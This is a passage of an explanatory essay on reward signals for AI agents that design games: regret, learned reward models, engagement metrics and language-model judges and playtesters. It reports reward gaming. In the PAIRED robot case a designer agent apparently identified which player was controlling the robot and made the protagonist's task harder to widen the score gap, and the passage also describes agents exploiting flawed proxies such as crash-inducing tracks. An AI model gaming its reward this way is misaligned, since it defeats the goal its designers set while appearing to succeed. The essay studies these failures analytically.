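| Trivial maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Impossible levels earn nothing because both players fail. In theory, the coin toss also earns nothing, but Dennis and colleagues let both players try each level several times and subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best one. They found this made the reward less noisy, but it also brings back the problem with luck. With four attempts each, the antagonist has a 94% chance of winning at least one coin toss, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The estimated regret is therefore about 0.44, close to the 0.5 that the moderate maze would get by the same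 calculation. The maze experiments didn't involve games of luck, but a designer agent that could add dice to its games might exploit this.

Regret also discourages the designer agent from making levels needlessly difficult. Suppose faster solutions score higher, and the protagonist fails at both a short maze and a long one. If the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short maze and 0.6 on the long one, the designer agent earns more reward for the short maze. It does best by choosing the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the designer agent has to find something harder.

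PAIRED's mazes grew more complex during training. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people, with 50 trials per method on each maze. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for players whose designer agent had been rewarded when they failed and none for players trained on random mazes. On another, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. This is good evidence that the method trains better players, but weak evidence that the mazes are fun, since the experiments measured only how well programs solved them.

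### When the designer agent could tell the players apart

In PAIRED, the designer agent and the antagonist both gain when the gap widens. This is harmless only while the two players face the same challenge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes a case where the players apparently faced different challenges.

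Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a robot control task in which the designer agent changed the resistance of the robot's joints while it was moving. The designer agent seemed to detect which player was controlling the robot. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores and raised the designer agent's reward, but the protagonist's training failed.

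The researchers never established how the designer agent told the two players apart. The players may have developed different ways of moving, so that the robot's position showed which one was controlling it. The antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that the designer agent could recognise.

This account is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which reports that PAIRED worked on the hopping robot. In that experiment, PAIRED kept the task possible without any limit on the forces, and its players coped better with changes in mass and friction than players whose designer agent was rewarded when they failed. Dharna and colleagues don't say how the failed attempt relates to that experiment, so the two reports may concern different versions of the task.

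The maze designer could not treat the players differently during play, because it finished each maze before either player entered. A designer agent that adjusts a game during play, for example by sending in more enemies, could do so. Even a designer agent that finishes the level first could still favour layouts that happen to suit the antagonist.

### Whether estimates of regret track learning

Many later systems estimate regret from a single player. One common estimate is the best score the player has achieved on a level minus the score its network predicts. Another averages how far the player's results exceeded its predictions.

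Both estimates can be wrong when the predictions are poor. Suppose a player always gets the maximum score of 1 on a level, but its network predicts 0.7. The first estimate gives a regret of 0.3, although the true regret is zero. On a solvable level that the player has never solved, the best score and the prediction may both be 0. The first estimate is then zero, although the true regret is 1.

Rutherford and colleagues checked these estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the robot never solved to levels it always solved. The estimate based on the best score had no correlation with $p(1-p)$ and a slight one with the success rate. The other estimate had a weak correlation with $p(1-p)$, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. Systems using these estimates therefore spent much of their training on levels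 from which the robot had little left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot's limited view of its surroundings made its predictions unreliable.

They also tried discarding all impossible levels and ranking the rest by failure rate, a score close to true regret. This worked very well, but when they left the impossible levels in, the same score did badly because it selected them. So the theory behind regret seems sound, but the common ways of estimating it don't work well. The experiments didn't include PAIRED's estimate, which compares two players, so they don't show whether it has the same fault.

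Their own, simpler method generated thousands of random levels, kept those with the highest $p(1-p)$, and trained on a mixture of these and new random ones. Players trained this way did better on their worst levels than players trained with the regret estimates, in both robot navigation and maze tasks. For a designer agent, this supports $p(1-p)$ as a measure of what a program can learn from, as long as the game involves no luck.

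### A program's learning curve and a person's

The main objection to all these rewards is that a program may not learn the way a person does. A person who sees a *Zelda* dungeon for the first time already knows what keys and doors are for. The player in Generative Playing Networks had to learn this, and it still struggled with unfamiliar levels after 50 million frames, or about 58 days of continuous play at ten frames a second.

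The difficulty of a level can vary even between programs of the same design. Gisslén and colleagues tested three such programs on newly generated platform tracks. The one trained with the designer agent finished 82% of its attempts at the easiest setting and 18% at the hardest. Another, trained on tracks built from simple random rules, finished 78% and 5%. The third, trained on a fixed set of tracks, finished none at either setting. These programs differed only in their training, while a person differs from all of them in many other ways.

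Newer agents based on language models start with much more general knowledge and can learn within hours. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 copies of one agent on identical simulated islands for 30 hours each, with no task. The agents explored, built things and kept notes. Afterwards they generally did better than inexperienced agents at tasks such as building a tall tower. Deleting the notes about a technique made them worse at the task that needed it, so they had evidently learned from experience.

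But one copy, unlike the other twelve, never recorded how to combine jumping with moving, and it didn't get onto a raised platform in 30 hours. A designer agent that used this copy as its test player would have received no reward for anything it put on the platforms. Cloos and colleagues also leave open whether such agents experience fun.

Schmidhuber's theory defines interest relative to a particular observer and predicts only that each observer will be most interested where it is learning fastest. A program and a person may therefore enjoy different things. Schmidhuber proposed testing this prediction on people by asking them to rate their enjoyment while they learned to predict unfamiliar sequences. Rewarding a designer agent for a program's learning progress would need a further test, in which people and the program learn the same set of games. The program's progress would be a useful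 reward only if it were fastest on the games that people enjoyed learning most.

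## Learning the reward from players' judgments and behaviour

People can say whether they enjoy a game, but a designer agent can't wait for their answer after every edit. Researchers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a program, called a *reward model*, to predict how people would judge something new. Its predictions can serve as the agent's reward.

### From choices to scores

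People use rating scales differently, so one player's 6 out of 10 may mean the same as another's 8. Comparisons avoid this problem because each person only has to say which of two games they prefer, as Ludi's volunteers did.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each game a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of someone preferring game A to game B depends only on the difference between their scores:

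$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose 20 people compare two mazes, and 15 prefer maze A to maze B. The odds are 15 to 5, or 3, so the best-fitting difference in score is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 12 of 20 people prefer B to a third maze, C, the difference between B and C is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If C's score is set to 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.50. The model then predicts that 82% of people would prefer A to C, even though nobody has compared those two mazes.

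Adding 100 to every score would change none of these predictions. The scores therefore suit a designer agent whose reward is the change in score after each edit, because any such constant cancels.

So far only three mazes have scores, and the agent needs one for every maze it makes. A reward model computes the score from the maze itself. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

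$$L(\theta)=-\sum \ln P_\theta(\text{chosen maze preferred to rejected maze}).$$

Suppose the model scores a maze by multiplying its number of junctions by θ. Mazes A, B and C have 9, 6 and 4 junctions. Fitting θ to only the choices between A and B gives about 0.37, while fitting it to only those between B and C gives about 0.20. The value that best fits all 40 choices is 0.31. With that value, a new maze with 12 junctions would score 0.93 more than A, so the model predicts that 72% of people would prefer it to A.

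The model also scores mazes unlike any that people compared. An empty 14 by 14 grid has 192 tiles from which a player can move in at least three directions. If each counts as a junction, the grid scores about 60 points, while A scores less than 3. A designer agent trained on this reward would learn to remove every wall. A better model would use more features, but an agent could still over-optimise it wherever people's choices provide no evidence.

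### Teaching a style by comparing clips

The same method works for short clips of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scored each clip by adding up the rewards a model predicted for its individual moments, so the model could learn from people's choices between whole clips which moments deserved a reward. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

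Microsoft's work on designer-centred reinforcement learning concerns a similar problem in games, where designers often want characters to act in a particular style. A designer may recognise a cautious guard but struggle to write a formula for caution. A penalty for speed, for example, might produce a guard that never moves. The designer can instead watch pairs of clips and choose the more cautious guard in each, and a reward model can learn from those choices. The guard can then be trained with this learned reward for style alongside an ordinary reward for patrolling.

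The designer's opinion may be exactly what a reward for style should represent, but it is weaker evidence of fun, because players may not enjoy meeting the guard that the designer prefers.

### How people judge games they have never played

Counting junctions was an arbitrary choice. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 board games to find features that do affect people's judgments. Players place pieces on a grid, and in most of the games the aim is to get a certain number in a row. The games differ in board size, the number needed and special rules, such as allowing only diagonal lines or giving one player an extra piece at the start.

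Collins and colleagues asked 246 people to rate how fun the games were, from 0 for the least fun game of this type to 100 for the most fun. Each person read the rules of about ten games and rated them without playing against anyone. Participants had to think about each game for at least a minute and could try out moves on an empty board.

The highest-rated games tended to have large boards and to require four or five in a row. But many games on 10 by 10 boards got below-average ratings, and no simple rule about board size would have found the favourite, a game on a 5 by 5 board in which getting three in a row loses.

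Collins and colleagues explain the ratings with a model they call the Intuitive Gamer, which simulates a few games between inexperienced players. Each simulated player looks only one move ahead and values moves that extend its own line, block the opponent's or lie near the centre. Making a line of length $n$ adds $2^n$ to a move's value, so three in a row adds 8. Blocking an opponent's three adds $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7, because people tend to give attack more weight than defence. The player usually chooses a move with a high total value, but not always the highest.

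The model predicts fun from three statistics:

- *Balance* is highest when each side wins half the games and none end in a draw.
- *Reward for thinking* is the share of games that the simulated player wins against one that moves at random.
- *Length* is the expected number of moves, with a penalty for games that are very short or very long.

GAVEL's score includes statistics similar to the first two, but its designers chose how to combine their statistics, while Collins and colleagues fitted the weights to people's ratings. All three statistics improved the predictions, and balance mattered more than the reward for thinking.

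Together, they explained 57% of the variation in the games' average ratings. To see how much any model could explain, Collins and colleagues split the raters in half and used one half's averages to predict the other's. This explained 60%, so the model did almost as well as another group of people.

Statistics from a stronger simulated player, which searched about five moves ahead, predicted the ratings less well. A designer agent that needs to predict how beginners will react to a game may therefore gain little from expert playouts. The weaker player is also much faster, taking about 9 milliseconds per move, while a Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 iterations took nearly six minutes.

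This is strong evidence about first impressions, at least for this family of games, but weaker evidence about enjoyment, since a game can sound fun and become dull after two rounds. A designer agent rewarded with these predictions would learn to make games that people expect to enjoy.

### A game that half the players love

The model predicts average ratings, which can hide large disagreements. Collins and colleagues found that people disagreed more about how fun a game was than about its expected result. Judgments from half the participants explained 82% of the variation in the other half's judgments of the expected result, compared with 60% for fun.

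They also discarded the 10% of ratings farthest from each game's average, usually two of about 20. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it can also remove the real preferences of a minority. If 18 people rate a game at 40 and two rate it at 100, discarding the two high ratings lowers the average from 46 to 40.

A split audience creates a bigger problem. Suppose half the players rate a tense bluffing game at 95 and the other half rate it at 15, for an average of 55. A designer agent rewarded by average ratings would pass over that game for a mild puzzle that nobody loves but everyone rates at 60.

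Whether this is a mistake depends on whether players can choose their game. If a teacher needs one game for a whole class, the puzzle may be the better choice. In a shop, people who hate bluffing can buy something else. A second game with the opposite appeal would also average 55, but a shop that sold both could offer every customer a game they rate at 95. An agent that scores each game by its own average would miss the benefit of offering both.

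Comparisons don't solve this problem. Half the players would choose the bluffing game and half the puzzle, so the Bradley–Terry model would give the two games equal scores. It would also give equal scores to two nearly identical puzzles if people chose between them at random. If 55% slightly preferred the puzzle and 45% strongly preferred the bluffing game, the puzzle would score higher, because a choice doesn't record how strong the preference is.

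A reward model can avoid some of this by predicting the whole spread of ratings, or by predicting ratings separately for different groups of players. The designer then has to decide whose enjoyment counts and how to combine the predictions into one reward. If the reward is the share of players who rate a game above 80, the bluffing game scores 50% and the puzzle scores zero.

### Learning from games that people invented

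In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent games rather than judge them. Each participant explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and made up a single-player game with a scoring system. Many of the games involved throwing balls into a bin or stacking blocks.

Davidson and colleagues translated 98 of the games into code. To get examples of worse games, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each by deleting a random part of the code and generating a random replacement. The replacements followed the grammar of the programming language but often made no sense in the game.

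They then trained a *fitness function* to tell the originals from the damaged copies. It computes 89 features of a game's code, such as whether the rules use every object they define, and adds them up with learned weights. If $f(g)$ is the fitness of an original game and $f(g_k)$ is the fitness of damaged copy $k$, training tries to maximise

$$\frac{e^{f(g)}}{e^{f(g)}+\sum_k e^{f(g_k)}}.$$

With only one damaged copy, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the original treated as the preferred game even though nobody has compared the two. The function therefore learns what human-made games have in common, without any data about fun.

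An evolutionary search used this function to create new games, keeping the fittest game of each of 2,000 kinds. The participants' own games covered only 47 of these kinds. A hundred other people then read descriptions of original and generated games and rated them from 1 to 5, without playing them. On the scale for fun, where 3 meant "moderately fun", the human-made games averaged 2.52 and generated games of the same kinds averaged 2.43. Generated games of kinds that no participant had invented averaged 2.07.

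Davidson and colleagues then tested whether fitness predicted the ratings after controlling for which of these three groups a game belonged to. A positive coefficient means fitter games got higher ratings.

| Rating | Coefficient for fitness |
|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.846 |
| Human-like | 0.570 |
| Fun to play | 0.396 |
| Creative | −0.486 |
| Difficult | −0.588 |

All five results were statistically significant at the 1% level. Impressively, the function predicted expected fun even though its training data contained no ratings. But fitter games also seemed easier and less creative. On the difficulty scale, 3 meant "appropriately difficult", and all three groups of games averaged between 2.5 and 2.7. The games were already slightly too easy on average, so making them easier would probably make them worse.

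Davidson and colleagues suspect that the function gives its highest scores to the most typical games. Several of its most heavily weighted features measure how closely a game's code resembles that of the human-made games. An agent that maximised fitness might therefore produce many variations on throwing a ball into a bin. People would understand each game at once and might find it fairly fun, but they would probably tire of the collection. The evolutionary search avoided this by keeping games of many kinds, but training a policy only to maximise fitness would not protect that variety.

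An agent optimising this function might also find games that look typical but make no sense. One generated game tells the player to throw golf balls into a bin, then deducts four points for each ball that lands there. Its fitness was 36.07, close to the 36.15 of a participant's game about throwing dodgeballs into a bin. During development, Davidson and colleagues had already looked for damaged games with high fitness and added features to catch their faults. An agent that optimised the function harder would presumably find more such faults.

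The people who rated the games also agreed little with one another. Davidson and colleagues note that a single objective for everyone has limits, and suggest fitting versions of it to individual preferences.

### Rewards from players' emotions

A rating of a whole game doesn't show which parts people enjoyed. Records of players' emotions during play are more detailed, and *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* describes how to build a reward from them. It uses data on the racing game *Solid Rally* from a collection in which over 100 people reported how their arousal (the intensity of an emotion, pleasant or unpleasant) rose and fell during play.

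They divided each recording into three-second windows, each with 29 measurements of the game, such as the car's speed and its distance from opponents. They labelled a window 1 if arousal had clearly risen since the previous one and 0 if it had clearly fallen, and left out windows with little change.

The designer agent builds a racetrack from straights, curves, loops and bridges. A computer-controlled car then drives three laps. Every three seconds, the system finds the recorded moments that most resemble the current one and averages their labels, giving closer matches more weight. If the three closest matches have labels of 1, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prediction is 0.8, which means arousal is probably rising.

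The agent's target is a pattern of arousal, such as a steady rise throughout the race. Its reward is

$$R=-D(A_{\text{predicted}},A_{\text{target}}),$$

where $D$ is the area between the predicted and target curves. A track that crosses itself gets −1,000.

The researchers built separate predictors for three groups of players. *Beginners* raced poorly. *Excited experts* raced well and reported rising arousal throughout, while *unexcited experts* reported a sharp rise at the start and then a gradual decline. The table shows the share of predictions that moved in the target direction, for random tracks and tracks made by the designer agent.

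| Players | Rising target, random | Rising target, agent | Falling target, random | Falling target, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 58.0% | 78.8% | 76.9% | 96.2% |
| Excited experts | 50.7% | 75.9% | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| Unexcited experts | 89.8% | 97.4% | 35.8% | 53.4% |

The agent beat random design for every group and target, including a third target in which arousal rose, fell and rose again. It matched or beat a genetic algorithm in every comparison, though the difference was often small. Like the genetic algorithm, it searched for one good track at a time and did not train a reusable policy.

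The excited experts had reported rising arousal, yet the system lowered their predicted arousal much more easily than it raised it. The opposite was true for the unexcited experts. The researchers suggest that the test car is partly responsible for this mismatch, because it drives about as well as a beginner and can't reproduce expert play. Leaving out small changes in arousal may also have distorted the data. If the excited experts' arousal rose gradually, many of the increases would have been too small to count.

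The reward therefore depends on three substitutions: the test car replaces the player, the predictor replaces the player's emotions, and arousal replaces enjoyment. Each can fail separately. The car accelerates constantly and ignores its opponents, so it has collisions that most people would avoid. Tracks meant to raise arousal had more loops and bridges, and the researchers think these may have raised predicted arousal partly by causing the car to make mistakes. In that case, the agent was earning reward for crashes. A crash might also raise a person's arousal, but through either excitement or annoyance.

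All the recordings came from a single track. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the predictor on new tracks and that people have not yet tested the results. So the experiment shows that an agent can optimise predicted arousal, but not that it can make a race more exciting for a human driver.

### Play time, return visits and spending

Game companies also have a much larger body of evidence about how long people play, whether they come back and how much they spend. They often call this *engagement*, and they can measure it without interrupting anyone.

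Engagement is some evidence of enjoyment. In another experiment by Collins and colleagues, pairs of strangers played some of the grid games for a bonus of 50 cents per win. Either player could propose a draw, and the other could accept or play on. Players rejected 59 of the 142 proposals. In an exploratory analysis, they were more willing to play on in games that a separate group had rated as fun, even after accounting for their expected winnings and the number of moves left.

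Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017) turned engagement into an objective for choosing opponents in *EOMM*, which stands for engagement-optimised matchmaking. Online games usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy fair matches most. Chen and colleagues instead predict the chance that each player will stop playing after a match, known as the *churn risk*. For players $i$ and $j$, the cost of a match is

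$$c_{ij}=\sum_o P_{ij}(o)\,\bigl[q_i(o)+q_j(o)\bigr],$$

where $P_{ij}(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$, and $q_i(o)$ is player $i$'s churn risk after it. The system then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

In this example with invented numbers, Ana and Carl are strong players, while Ben and Dina are weak. Ana has just lost several matches, so her churn risk is 10% after another loss and 4% after a win. The other three have a 3% risk whether they win or lose. If the system pairs players of equal skill, Ana plays Carl, with an even chance of winning and an average risk of 7%. The four players' risks add up to 16%. If Ana plays Ben instead and has a 90% chance of winning, her risk falls to 4.6% and the total falls to 13.6%. Across a million such groups of four, the second arrangement would keep about 24,000 more players.

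The system therefore gives Ana an easy win and Ben a probable loss. The calculation doesn't include whether either of them enjoys the match. It also looks only one match ahead, like a reward with a discount factor of zero, so it ignores how Ben's churn risk would change if he were regularly given matches he will probably lose.

Chen and colleagues showed that matching players of equal skill is optimal for engagement only under simplified assumptions. In simulations based on data from an Electronic Arts game, their method retained more players than existing methods did. The simulations can't show whether those players were having more fun.

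A designer agent with the same objective could change much more than the opponent. It could increase play time by making players walk further between tasks, or increase return visits by adding a daily prize that players lose if they miss a day. Either change could raise the reward without making the game more enjoyable. A short game that people remember for years could score poorly on both measures.

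Spending has similar problems, because a reward based on revenue would count unwanted purchases as successes. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission announced that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, would pay $245 million over claims that it had used confusing button layouts and other tricks to get players to make such purchases.

### Enjoyment or compulsion

Defenders of engagement as a measure can reply that people know their own interests. Games compete with every other use of free time, and a bored player can usually stop. This argument is strongest when stopping is easy and the player loses nothing by it. Behavioural data also avoids some weaknesses of surveys, such as careless answers and poor memory.

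Critics answer that people can feel driven to continue something they no longer enjoy. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder includes impaired control over gaming and continuing to play despite negative consequences. Most players don't have this disorder, but a milder form of this conflict is familiar. For example, someone may log in every evening to protect a streak and feel relieved when it ends.

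Total play time can't distinguish these cases. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) followed nearly 39,000 players of seven games, using publishers' records of their play time. They found little or no evidence that playing more affected well-being in either direction, though people's reasons for playing did seem to matter. This is evidence against long hours being harmful in themselves, but it also gives a designer agent little reason to treat extra hours as a benefit.

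Much of the dispute therefore depends on why a person keeps playing, which usage records rarely show. Psychologists studying motivation have traditionally used either behaviour or people's own reports. *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) used both engagement and players' ratings of levels to study how learning progress affects enjoyment. With both measures, a researcher can at least see where the two differ. If a change to a game increases play time but lowers ratings, the extra hours are poor evidence of fun, yet a designer agent rewarded only for play time would keep the change.

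## Using language models as judges and playtesters

A reward model needs human ratings for the kind of game it will judge, but a language model can do without them because its training text includes a great deal of writing about games. It can judge a game from its rulebook or screenshots within seconds, as often as a designer agent needs. By 2026, researchers were building systems in which one language model writes a game, another plays it and a third judges it.

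### Rating fun from a description

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins and colleagues tested the simplest use of such a judge. They gave language models the rules of the 121 grid games and asked them to rate how fun each game was. People had already rated the same games without playing them. Each model rated every game 20 times, to match the roughly 20 human ratings per game.

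Models that answered immediately matched people's average ratings poorly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, generally came closer, but a more advanced model wasn't always closer than an older one. One game split people into two camps, and most of the models missed the split.

The written steps show which factors the models considered. Nearly all of them discussed challenge and strategy. Balance came up in only 48% to 86% of the answers, depending on the model, even though it is a better predictor of people's ratings of these games than how much the games reward thinking.

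Collins and colleagues also asked the models to predict the results of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5 came closer to the results of perfect play than the company's older model o3 did, but its predictions were further from people's. So, as with simulated players, a stronger model may be a worse guide to how beginners see a game. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may rate fun differently.

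### Five kinds of board game player

A single rating also hides differences in taste. In *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate five kinds of board game player. They collected 1,727 rulebooks and about 150,000 reviews, then sorted the reviewers by what they seemed to value. For example, "system purists", who care about sound mechanics and balance, gave the party game *Unspeakable Words* an average of 2.9 out of 10, while "social lubricators", who want a lively table, gave it 6.9.

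MeepleLM receives a rulebook and a description of one kind of player. It picks out the important rules, infers what will happen when people follow them, and predicts how this kind of player will feel about the experience. It then writes a review and a rating. Because it never plays the game, its account of what happens in play is an informed guess.

Li and colleagues tested MeepleLM on 207 games that weren't in its training data, with 100 simulated reviews per game. The table compares it with GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, and with a version of MeepleLM without a rulebook. The "error in spread" measures how far the simulated ratings would have to move to match the real distribution. Kendall's tau, which MORTAR also uses, measures whether the model puts the games in the right order.

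| Model | Average error | Error in spread | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeepleLM | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| MeepleLM without the rulebook | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

MeepleLM was much better than GPT-5.1 at predicting the level and spread of the ratings, but hardly better at ranking the games. If there are no ties, its tau of 0.28 means it ranked 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-5.1.

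In the last row, the model without the rulebook could not predict which of two games people liked more, yet its average error was smaller than GPT-5.1's because it had learned what ratings are typical. That doesn't help a designer agent, which needs a reward that reflects whether its latest change made the game better or worse.

The reviews may be more useful than the ratings. In a blind test, ten people preferred MeepleLM's reviews to GPT-5.1's in about three-quarters of comparisons. However, Li and colleagues matched the mix of simulated players for each game to its real reviewers, whereas the designer of a new game would have to guess who will play it.

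### How a build-and-play loop works

Other systems do play the game. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, describe one called Play2Code. It works in rounds:

1. A coding agent reads a short description and writes a browser game.
2. A playtesting agent plays the game by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. It can't see the code.
3. The playtester writes a summary of what happened and a list of suggested fixes. If enemies stand still when they should patrol, for instance, it suggests checking what triggers the patrol.
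4. The coding agent decides which fixes to make and produces the next version.

The loop ends after five rounds, or earlier if the playtester is confident that it has finished the game. It took just over three rounds on average.

A separate judge, running on GPT-5.5, then plays the final version and marks each checklist item as passed or failed. The checklists are part of PlaytestArena, a set of 200 game-writing tasks that Huang and colleagues created. The playtester never sees the checklists, so the coding agent can't work through the items one by one.

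Experts wrote the checklists, and every item had to describe something a tester can observe. "The spawn rate increases each wave" was acceptable, but "the difficulty curve feels right" was not. The score measures whether a game does what its description asked for, so a dull game can get full marks.

Most loops of this kind don't train the model that writes the game. They only add feedback to its instructions as text. If that text includes a score, the score is a target for the current game, not a training reward. As in a search, a flaw in the score therefore affects only that game, although Play2Code saves written notes for later projects. These loops also optimise much less than PCGRL does, revising each game only a handful of times.

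Across three language models, Play2Code's games passed an average of 66.8% of the checklist items. Games from a system that repeatedly built and inspected its code without playing the games averaged 52.2%, and games written in a single attempt averaged 29.7%. When Huang and colleagues removed the playtester from the GPT-5.4 version, its score fell from 72.3% to 58.7%.

People also played all 200 games and filled in the same checklists. The judge agreed with people on 87.9% of items, and people agreed with one another on 91.4%. This is good evidence that the judge can tell whether a game works as described. But nobody asked people whether the revised games were more fun, so Play2Code's gain shows only that the revised games meet their requirements better.

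In a separate test with 20 attempts per level, the best agent completed 82% of levels and people completed 92%. The gap was widest in platform games, where agents often mistime their jumps. A playtester with this weakness may be unable to tell an unfair jump from its own slow reactions.

Models also differ in what they report. GPT-5.4 mostly reported bugs and unresponsive controls, while nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about how the game looked. The choice of playtester therefore influences the kind of game produced. When five graduate students replaced the model as playtester for 50 of the games, scores were higher in every round.

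### AAAWorld compares a checklist with players

A checklist score is a good target only if it rises when people would like the game more. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AAAWorld*. In each task, a coding agent receives the name of a commercial game from the online store Steam and must build an original browser game with the same core mechanics. Agents produced 979 playable versions across the 135 tasks in the main study.

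An automatic judge running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened each version in a browser. It first ran six basic tests, such as whether the page loads and the screen isn't blank, and gave zero to any version that failed one. It then ran up to 41 checks, including whether the keys respond, whether the score updates and whether the game restarts properly. A version's score was the percentage of available points it earned.

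The human judges were 63 playtesters who had passed an interview and a trial session. For each task, they read about the commercial game and watched a video of it. They then played the generated version, without knowing which model had made it, and rated from 0 to 100 how close it came to the original. They also graded its stability, playability, visuals and response to the player's actions. Every version received at least ten ratings.

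The automatic scores averaged 84.8 and the human ratings 39.9. The two also put the games in different orders. If the orders had matched, the gap in averages could have been harmless. The rank correlation was 0.174, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is roughly equivalent to ordering 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

Disagreement among the playtesters explains only a small part of this. The reliability of their average ratings was 0.727, so a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.85. Among the 715 versions with automatic scores of at least 80, the correlation was only 0.025.

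These correlations exclude the 31 versions that failed the basic tests. The automatic judge was presumably right about most of them, so it can still serve as a filter, as GAVEL's low-compute early tests do. But its score barely indicates which of two working games is better.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. On the 30 easiest tasks, the automatic judge gave Anthropic's Opus 5.5 a higher average score than GPT-6 Astra, 86.8 to 82.0, but people preferred Astra's games, 46.6 to 40.9. The judge ran on Astra, so it wasn't simply favouring its own model.

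The human ratings are seriously limited too, since they mostly capture first impressions. The median session lasted only 73 seconds, which is long enough to notice inverted steering or an ugly landscape, but not to learn whether a strategy game stays interesting. The ratings are still much better evidence of enjoyment than a checklist.

### Four rounds of feedback

Zhou and colleagues then tested what happens when the automatic score guides revisions. GPT-6 Astra wrote a first version for each of 15 tasks using two *harnesses*, Codex and OpenCode. A harness is the software that lets a language model edit files and run programs. Astra then revised each of these 30 games three times under four separate conditions:

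- With *fixed instructions*, it was told to add content, then to test the game, then to polish it. It received no score or criticism.
- With *automatic feedback*, it received the automatic score and a list of the checks that the game had failed.
- With *developer feedback*, it received short criticisms from at least three experienced developers.
- With *player feedback*, it received the playtesters' average ratings and a summary of their comments.

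The table shows the change from the first version to the fourth.

| Condition | Automatic score, Codex | Human rating, Codex | Automatic score, OpenCode | Human rating, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | +1.8 | +0.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| Automatic feedback | +3.5 | −3.7 | +4.5 | −3.0 |
| Developer feedback | +1.5 | +3.9 | +3.5 | +2.6 |
| Player feedback | +3.6 | +5.2 | +2.3 | +4.9 |

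Automatic feedback raised the automatic score, but players thought the games got worse. This happened after only three revisions, without any training. Players also preferred games made with fixed instructions to those made with automatic feedback, even though the fixed instructions gave the agent no information about what was wrong. In Codex, player feedback raised the automatic score slightly more than automatic feedback did.

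This is partly because the first versions already had automatic scores of about 88, in the range where the score had almost no relationship to people's ratings. A game at that level might lose points for not adapting to a resized window, which few players would notice.

That explains why the games didn't improve. They may have got worse because every revision risks breaking something. With automatic feedback, 47% of revisions in Codex and 33% in OpenCode lowered at least one of the four grades people gave. With fixed instructions, the figures were 40% and 31%, but those instructions also called for new content, which may have made up for the damage. The automatic feedback told the agent to preserve working features and fix the reported faults, so the agent had less reason to add anything players would enjoy.

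Player feedback was better than automatic feedback at fixing what people disliked. The first versions received 32 grades below B, the middle of the scale. Player feedback raised 29 of them to at least a B, while automatic feedback raised only seven.

The size of the advantage is less certain. By the fourth version, player feedback led automatic feedback by 8.9 points in Codex and 7.9 in OpenCode. But 159 of the 420 final ratings in the player feedback condition came from people who had already given feedback on the same task. They didn't know which condition a game came from, but they might have recognised a change they had asked for. Without their ratings, the lead shrinks to 3.7 points in Codex and 5.0 in OpenCode.

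The comparison also favours player feedback because the agent received ratings on the same scale that later determined its success. People did prefer the games, but a different group of players, or the same group after an hour of play, might not.

### A judge trained on human ratings

A judge that has learned from players might be a better target than the checklist. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict the typical human rating of a game from 16 frames of recorded play. They tested it on games from 25 tasks that it hadn't seen in training. In the table, a "clear pair" is two versions of the same task whose human ratings differ by more than chance would explain.

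| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation | Clear pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, before training | 30.5 | 0.380 | 77.2% |
| The same model, after training | 7.5 | 0.383 | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no extra training | 24.8 | 0.381 | 76.3% |

Training made the judge's scores much more accurate, an improvement in *calibration*, but barely changed how it ranked the games. Suppose people rate two games 35 and 45, and an untrained judge rates them 65 and 75. Subtracting 30 from each of the judge's scores makes them match the human ratings exactly, but the ranking was already correct and stays the same.

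Calibration helps in deciding when a game is good enough to release, but a designer agent rewarded for changes in score needs more accurate rankings. On a separate development set of 25 tasks, training raised the rank correlation from 0.291 to 0.401, so the lack of improvement in the final test may be partly due to chance.

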